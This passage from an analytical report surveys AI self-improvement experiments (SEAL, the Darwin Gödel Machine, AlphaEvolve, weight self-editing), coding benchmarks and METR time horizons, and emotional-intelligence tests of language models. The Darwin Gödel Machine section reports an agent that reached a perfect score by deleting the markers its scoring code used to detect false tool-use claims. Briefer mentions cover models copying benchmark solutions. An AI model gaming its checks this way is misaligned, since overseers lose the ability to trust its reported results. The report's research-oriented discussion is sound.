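1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", which here is a list of statements that follow from it.
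2. Software trains the model on those statements, which changes its weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers repeat this with five self-edits per passage, find the one that led to the best answers, and train the original model to write more self-edits like it.

In the first three steps, the model learns about one passage, and in the fourth it learns to write better study notes. During this practice, it carries the improved note-writing into the next round but not the facts, because the fourth step starts from the weights the model had before it studied the passage.

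The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights and is small by current standards. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after studying either one passage or 200 passages together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own notes, before any practice at writing them | 39.7 | 41.0 |
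| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Zweiger and colleagues lead with the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%, of which learning to write better notes accounts for 7.3 points. The notes the model wrote before any practice had already raised the score to 39.7%. With 200 passages, learning to write better notes accounts for only 2.8 points. Even at its best score, the model missed more than half the questions on a passage it had just studied, although it answers questions about the same passages well when they are in its context window.

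A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, Chollet's reasoning test, in which the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and has to complete another. Each self-edit was a choice of training settings, such as how fast to adjust the weights and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. After practice at choosing settings, a very small model succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), with five attempts at each of eight test puzzles. It succeeded in 20% of attempts without the practice and in none without any change to its weights. Settings designed by people solved all the puzzles. The result shows that a model can learn to configure its own training, but it doesn't measure performance on ARC puzzles in general, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

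SEAL requires a lot of computing time, since testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. Each round of practice used 50 passages with five self-edits apiece, which takes two or three hours if they run one after another, even for a small model and a few pages of text. SEAL also needs somebody to supply questions about each passage. A program can use the rules of Go to determine who won, but an ordinary document doesn't come with questions to test what a model has learned. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in view, though a model that misread the passage would presumably write bad ones.

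### The loss of earlier skills

A more basic limit on SEAL is **catastrophic forgetting**, in which new learning damages old learning. Many facts and skills in a neural network depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with a passage about medieval France may spoil an answer about photosynthesis.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this by giving SEAL a series of passages, updating its weights after each one, and then asking it about all the earlier ones. Scores on the earlier passages fell gradually as the updates accumulated, but didn't collapse. SEAL's learning therefore lasts beyond the session, but it doesn't meet the full definition of continual learning, which requires the system to keep what it already knew.

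*STABLE* (2025) attributes the forgetting to SEAL accepting updates without checking them first. It adds a check that measures the damage each update would do, and rejects or shrinks the harmful ones. This protects old knowledge partly by blocking new knowledge, so the trade-off remains but is easier to control.

Forgetting is one reason why companies normally leave a model's weights unchanged after release, and it shows up in broad tests of ability. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives long-term memory storage a tenth of the marks and scores both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 0% on it. Overall, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, as O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, so two years of rapid progress elsewhere had not improved the memory storage score. With these weightings, a model that was perfect at everything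 else would score only 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe very long context windows as a "contortion" that hides the weakness, because the model has to reread everything instead of remembering it.

### Lasting learning in 2026

By December 2026, the newest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. But that year's experiments on lasting learning changed the weights of much smaller models.

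Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology for adding recent events to a model that has already been trained. To ensure that the answers were not already in any model's training data, the researchers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup. A second language model turned these events into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and the first model trained on this material. Gemma 3, an open model, then answered 79.07% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.73% using a rival method. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 73.67% and 63.32%.

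These scores are much higher than SEAL's, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The updated models sometimes got exact numbers wrong, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and looking the number up in a database worked better. Synapse shows lasting learning, but it is hardly self-learning, since researchers chose the material and ran the training. They also haven't tested whether Synapse can keep up with real news from week to week.

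A preprint from 16 November 2026 comes closer to the popular idea of a machine that rewrites itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights, graded answers on practice maths problems, and a workspace for writing Python. They switched off the usual training tools, so the model had to decide directly which weights to change. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

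In eight reported sessions with a stricter procedure, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. Another raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and the third by 0.5, which could easily be luck. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

The gains did not accumulate, because every session started from the original weights. The model improved itself in two separate attempts, but it did not use either improvement to make further ones. The work had not been peer reviewed when The Rio Times described it, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

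Two weeks earlier, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators had reported a much bigger gain when one model edited another. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* explains that Astra was fixing a known bug, which makes the sixfold rise less surprising, and that the models it edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same. Astra engineered a change in another model but did not learn from doing so, since its own weights stayed the same.

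### Learning unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

Frontier models have made far more progress at learning within a session. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it.

Unlike most tests, this one scores players on how many actions they take as well as on whether they finish. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A program that finished by trying everything would score badly. This follows Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, but the test measures efficiency only by the number of moves. It doesn't count the computation behind each move or the vast amount of training before the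 first one.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. GPT-5.5 got 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) ranked that model first on 24 July, with 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

Astra had the same weights in both runs, but the harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work remained available to it. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, it condenses it instead of dropping parts.

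OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters so much. In the official harness of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game afresh. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared as well. A person would play badly too if they forgot after each move why they had made it and had only a few jottings to go on. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed the same pattern:

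| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different levels of effort, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

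ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The adapter better reflects what people get when they use the product. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies raises a fairness problem, but is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. Many people did not report them clearly. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

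With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. It considers the result real progress but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the world mostly doesn't. The baseline also represents an ordinary member of the public, whereas a threshold definition of superintelligence would require a system to far outperform the best players, and to do so in much more than games.

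Astra keeps none of this learning after a game ends, because the harness clears the record and the model's weights do not change during play. In another test, Astra had a workspace for running code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. Somebody could save those programs for the next player, which would improve the whole system without changing the model.

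### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own harness

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. The agent can rewrite the code for its tools and its way of working, but the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes.

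The process begins with an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the records of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
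4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.

On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The changes were sensible but ordinary, such as letting the agent view particular lines of a file instead of the whole file, and having it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

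On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks. When the researchers ran the same two agents on the whole benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, still more than double. Some shrinkage is normal when people pick the best of many candidates, because the top score is usually partly due to luck.

The improvements also worked with a different model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the original SWE-bench agent, slightly less than its predecessor, and 59.5% in the improved agent. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having seen it, so the changes didn't help on only one test.

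The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore improved its tools, and the improvements last because they are saved in files. The language model itself did not learn, and was as good at programming after two weeks as at the start. Zhang and colleagues say the model's abilities limit the whole system, and they would like a future version to rewrite its training code as well.

The system also depends on a trustworthy score. In a side experiment, the researchers used the system to reduce an agent's false claims to have run its tools. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect such claims. AlphaGo Zero could not do anything similar because it had no way to alter the rules of Go.

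### AlphaEvolve's measured gains

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same kind of search to programs other than itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator, code that scores candidate programs. Language models then propose changes, the evaluator scores the changed programs, and the best of the correct ones go back into the pool for further changes.

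DeepMind reported these gains:

- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.
- A basic operation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- A method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers needed 48 multiplications. The best previous method, from 1969, needed 49.
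- On about 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in roughly 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

The company measured the savings in its own data centres, so outsiders can't easily check them. The mathematical results are easier to check, because anyone can verify that the 48 multiplications give the right answer. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on anything unique to Google.

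People still have to decide what counts as better, which can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months adjusting their instructions and scoring rules until AlphaEvolve's solutions were valid. They often discovered a constraint only when AlphaEvolve broke it. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language models' weights stay fixed while the programs they write improve, so AlphaEvolve doesn't become more skilled from one project to the next.

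### Faster training code and recursive self-improvement

Anthropic tests its models on a task closer to AI research. Each model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. Over a year, the speed-up its models achieved rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

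A speed-up of 52 times means that a training run of 52 hours would take one. This is impressive programming, but the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, and the same gain is unlikely on code that experts have spent years tuning. Google's engineers had already tuned the Gemini code when AlphaEvolve found a 23% speed-up in one operation. The rise from 3 to 52 times occurred across successive models, each with fixed weights. It shows that Anthropic's later models are much better at this job, but it doesn't show that any model improved itself.

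Recursive self-improvement, as in Good's argument, requires the improved system to produce the next improvement. Anthropic's task covers one part of such a loop. To complete the loop, the company would have to use the faster code to train a successor, and the successor would have to be better at speeding up code as a result.

AlphaEvolve did complete a loop, because Gemini models propose its changes and one of those changes cut Gemini's training time, though by only 1%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms already cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third every year. At that rate, a 1% reduction equals about three days of ordinary progress. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1% in each of ten generations, the total reduction would be about 10% (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Faster training also doesn't make a model more capable unless the company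 uses the extra time for something useful.

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers better evidence because Zhang and colleagues tested whether the recursion made any difference. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so its descendants got better at programming but never made changes themselves. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, whereas they kept rising for longer when improved agents made the changes. This is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, confined to an agent's harness and to programming. The agents also couldn't alter the search procedure, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

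Other, less restricted systems can also edit the procedure by which they make changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on a whole line of descent. This could help because an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants. In the original experiment, two of the versions that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents.

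Recursive self-improvement doesn't necessarily accelerate. SEAL's note-writing is mildly recursive, since each round of practice starts from a model that already writes better notes, but most of the gain came in the first two rounds. An intelligence explosion would need gains that stay large as the work gets harder, and none of these experiments ran long enough, or covered a broad enough range of abilities, to test that. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems are already improving their successors in a less visible way, by creating or selecting better training data. Outsiders can't measure this effect from a benchmark score, because developers also change many other things in each new model.

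## Tests of coding against human programmers

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50%, but those scores don't show how it compares with a human programmer. In the popular view, a superintelligence writes code at least as well as people do. Whether a system meets that standard depends on which people it is compared with and which coding tasks they are given.

The same system could be superhuman at one programming job and worse than a junior employee at another. A short function, such as one that finds the second-largest number in a list, takes a professional a couple of minutes and a beginner perhaps half an hour. A contest problem may take a prize-winning student an hour and defeat most professionals, because it depends on a mathematical trick that they rarely need at work. But a professional who has maintained a large program for years may find a fault in it in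 ten minutes, while the student spends a day reading files. A project that lasts for months also involves much besides coding, such as finding out what the customer wants.

### The superhuman coder

One unusually exact definition of better-than-human coding comes from the forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that appeared in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a **superhuman coder** as an AI system that meets three conditions:

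- With 5% of its computing budget, an AI company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each agent completes the coding tasks in AI research in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best engineer would need.
- The agents can do this in every specialism that the company's researchers have.

To meet the definition, a company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 agents, which together could do as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not choosing which experiment to run.

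The human baseline is the best engineer at a leading company, so it is very high and varies by company. A company with few chips might be unable to run enough agents, so the same model could be a superhuman coder at one company but not at another.

Lifland and Jurkovic also describe what separates good test results from a superhuman coder. Each step keeps the difficulties of the previous one and adds another:

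1. The system completes projects that take people about a month, at least 80% of the time. It changes up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and ready-made tests.
2. It works on much larger programs, with more than 500,000 lines.
3. It has no ready-made tests and only a vague description of what to deliver.
4. It handles several projects that have to work together.
5. It does all this on the exact projects that AI companies pursue.
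6. It reaches the required speed and cost.

In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the first superhuman coder was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. Both were very unsure, with Lifland's 80% range running from 2026 to beyond 2050.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

The best-known coding tests stop well before the first of those steps. SWE-bench uses faults that programmers have already fixed, and each problem works as follows:

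1. Researchers find an "issue", a report of a fault or a missing feature, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also find the change that resolved it.
2. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the change.
3. It edits the code. The set of edits is called a patch.
4. Software runs the project's tests on the patched code. The model hasn't seen these tests, and it solves the problem only if the code passes them.

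The original *SWE-bench* (2023) has 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them, or about 45.

Some of the problems were unfair because they had vague descriptions, overly specific tests or complicated set-up requirements, as *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team responded with SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that people had checked. By February 2026, the best score on it was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The rise from 1.96% partly reflects the change to a fairer set of problems, but most of it must come from better models and harnesses.

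That month, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and stopped using the benchmark. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the highest score anyone could reasonably expect.

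One of OpenAI's examples is a problem from pylint, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code. The problem's tests try to load a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that does the same work under another name fails. Another example comes from sympy, an algebra library. The original change fixed three faults, and the tests check all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one.

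OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The two flaws make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original pylint fix will call its function "get_annotation" and pass, while a model that works out a good fix will probably fail. A score well above 84% would therefore be a reason to suspect memorisation.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes its problems as harder, more varied, and based on code that models hadn't seen, and the leading models scored considerably lower on them. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking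 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

Neither set of problems has a useful human score. The programmers who wrote the original fixes would get 100%, because the tests match their work. Other professionals would fail many of the broken problems for the same reasons that models do, so a score of 80.9% could be above or below theirs.

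Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. An agent gets a command line, the text interface through which programmers control a computer, and a job such as setting up a server. Software then checks whether the machine is in the right state. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed 77.3% of the jobs in the test's second version. Comparing that score with human performance would require giving programmers the same jobs under the same limits.

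### Programming contests

Programming contests allow a direct comparison between AI systems and humans. At the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university students, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit. The best student team solved 11, and a Google system solved 10. OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on the first attempt and needed nine submissions for the hardest.

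The human baseline is very strong, since the students had beaten thousands of other teams. The equipment was less equal, because each team of three students shares one computer, whereas a company can run many copies of a model at once. Even so, the result is good evidence that the system could outperform the best student teams at this kind of problem.

But a contest leaves out most of what programmers do. The organisers state each problem completely, and a correct answer exists. Contestants start with an empty file, so they don't have to understand somebody else's code or avoid breaking it. Their programs are short, and nobody has to maintain them afterwards. Contestants also learn within minutes whether a submission is right, which let OpenAI's system keep trying until its ninth attempt. At work, a programmer may not learn of a fault in released payroll software until people don't get paid.

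### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to put tasks of very different sizes on one scale. It measures each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's **50% time horizon** is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
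2. It averages the times of the successful attempts to get the length of each task. It uses a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For some tasks without reliable timings, it relies on estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

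Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, and its ratio of successes to failures halves whenever task length doubles. It will succeed on about 33% of four-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore two hours and its 80% horizon is thirty minutes.

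A two-hour horizon measures how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

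The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for other models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
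| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These figures depend on the choice of tasks. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the estimate rose after METR (2026) re-tested 14 models on a larger set of tasks.

### Readings above 16 hours

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs plenty of tasks that an agent fails in order to find where its success rate falls to 50%. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of its limit.

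In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it needed longer ones. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

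This figure is second-hand, and Kinniment and colleagues describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The human comparison also becomes much more expensive when it requires timing several professionals on a month-long project instead of one on a half-hour task.

The models did much worse on the new open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the difference to training. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, but nobody has an automatic test for a good research direction.

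### Disputes over the human baseline

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. He also thinks the tasks are too unlike real work, because they involve no other people and very few have penalties for mistakes. He concludes that the graph shows almost nothing of substance. That seems too strong, since GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of about 180 on the same tasks, and no plausible timing error could explain all of that difference. His objection is much stronger against the claim that a model equals a professional who has a week to do the work.

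METR accepts part of this criticism. The people it times are new to the task, so it compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. It says its time estimates are probably too long for somebody who already knows the project.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that an expert in the relevant field may be as much as ten times faster than METR's programmers. He also compares METR's figures with records of real work at AI companies. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take its programmers four hours, with an 80% success rate. For real tasks, Naam's estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty instructions and tools, and about nine minutes at Google.

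Much of that gap could come from the human baseline. If a specialist is ten times faster, a four-hour METR task takes them 24 minutes, which isn't far from Naam's figure for OpenAI. But OpenAI had newer models than Mythos Preview by the time of its latest data, and Naam calculates that projections from METR's results exceed OpenAI's real performance 33-fold. A tenfold difference between programmers can't explain all of this gap, so real work must be harder for AI in other ways too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success on 46% of its research tasks of two to four hours in October, double the rate in March.

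### Reliability over several steps

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% standard. He argues that a graph based on success only half the time doesn't address reliability, and that software engineers may oversee projects that last months or years.

If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will correctly complete a project of ten dependent steps about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). To complete the project correctly 80% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 98% of the time.

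Feedback makes the agent much more likely to finish the project. If a test catches every mistake and the agent gets one more attempt at each step, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 96% and it completes the project about 66% of the time. This helps explain why models do so well at work that software can check. It also shows why Lifland and Jurkovic treat the loss of ready-made tests as a separate difficulty. Without those tests, an undetected mistake in step two can spoil the remaining eight.

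METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar to the trends at 50% and 80%, though the horizon itself could be far shorter.

### Trials with working programmers

Tests of AI working alone don't show how much it helps a programmer. METR studied this effect in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to the summary in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

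The developers chose real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Without random assignment, developers might have saved AI for the easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown was very uncertain. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Programmers' own impressions are therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps them, at least when they know the code this well.

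The first trial's result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both intervals include no effect. They run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

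METR considers even these results unreliable, and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

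*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analyses the data and supports this explanation. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, the average would be too low.

Both trials compare a person using AI with the same person working without it, so they don't directly test whether the AI codes better than the person. An agent could save a developer time even if it were worse at every task, or save little despite being better if checking its work took as long as doing the task.

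METR has also compared the cost of people and AI, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human working time, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and on budgets above about $3,300 people were better value in every case. These gains are much smaller than Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, as one would expect, because people had already tuned the contest code heavily.

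### Whether coding could establish superintelligence

No single result of these kinds could show that a system codes at or above the human level in general. The ICPC result came closest to a fair match, but it covered only contest problems. A stronger test would give new, unpublished projects to an agent and to professionals who already knew the code, with equal budgets, and have other programmers judge the results months later. Its findings would still apply only to those projects and professionals. Showing that a system is a superhuman coder would require records of a whole company's work, because the definition covers every kind of coding in AI research.

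A broad claim is much easier to refute than to establish. A system that regularly fails at an ordinary part of professional programming, such as working from a vague description, isn't better than professionals at programming as a whole, however many contests it wins.

Coding is also weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person, because a machine's skills don't necessarily go together the way a person's tend to. In METR's latest results, the generation of models that can finish a week's worth of programming couldn't design one evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use.

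The case for coding as a route to superintelligence is stronger, but it also has limits. Suppose coding takes up 40% of an AI research project's time. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would go only about 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6), because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Researchers could gain more by changing how they work, for example by running twenty small experiments where they once had time for two, if they had enough chips.

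## Tests of emotional and ethical judgement

Researchers who test emotional and ethical judgement have to rely on people, because software can't check whether a letter of condolence is any good the way it can check whether a program passes its tests. They either compare a system's answers with an answer key written by experts or ask readers which answer they prefer.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

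In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests that psychologists had developed for people. In one question, a colleague who is losing his job starts to cry ten minutes before the test-taker's meeting. The options include listening until he calms down, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and telling him the meeting is too important to miss.

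The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The table compares their average scores with those of the people on whom psychologists first tried each test.

| Test | Questions | Task | Basis of the answer key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 44 | Choose the best action for someone in distress | Experts' judgement | 78% | 52% |
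| STEU | 42 | Work out what someone feels, or what caused a feeling | A theory of which situations produce which emotions | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20 | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Typical signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | 28 | Choose helpful thoughts about one's own bad day at work | Strategies that psychologists class as helpful or harmful | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | 20 | Respond to somebody else's feelings at work | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

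Overall, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 76%.

Most of the answer keys come from psychological theory. The theory behind GECo Management distinguishes five ways of handling conflict, such as compromise and avoidance, and each is the right answer to exactly four of the 20 questions. A model trained on psychology textbooks has an advantage over a student who hasn't read them. The scores therefore show that the models can identify what psychologists recommend, which is useful but may not be what would help a particular colleague.

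Memorisation probably doesn't explain the result. The complete questions for the first three tests are available online, but those for GECo Regulation are under copyright. If the models' lead had come mostly from memorisation, it should have been smallest on GECo Regulation. Instead it was largest, at 30 points, compared with 26, 18 and 18 on the other three tests.

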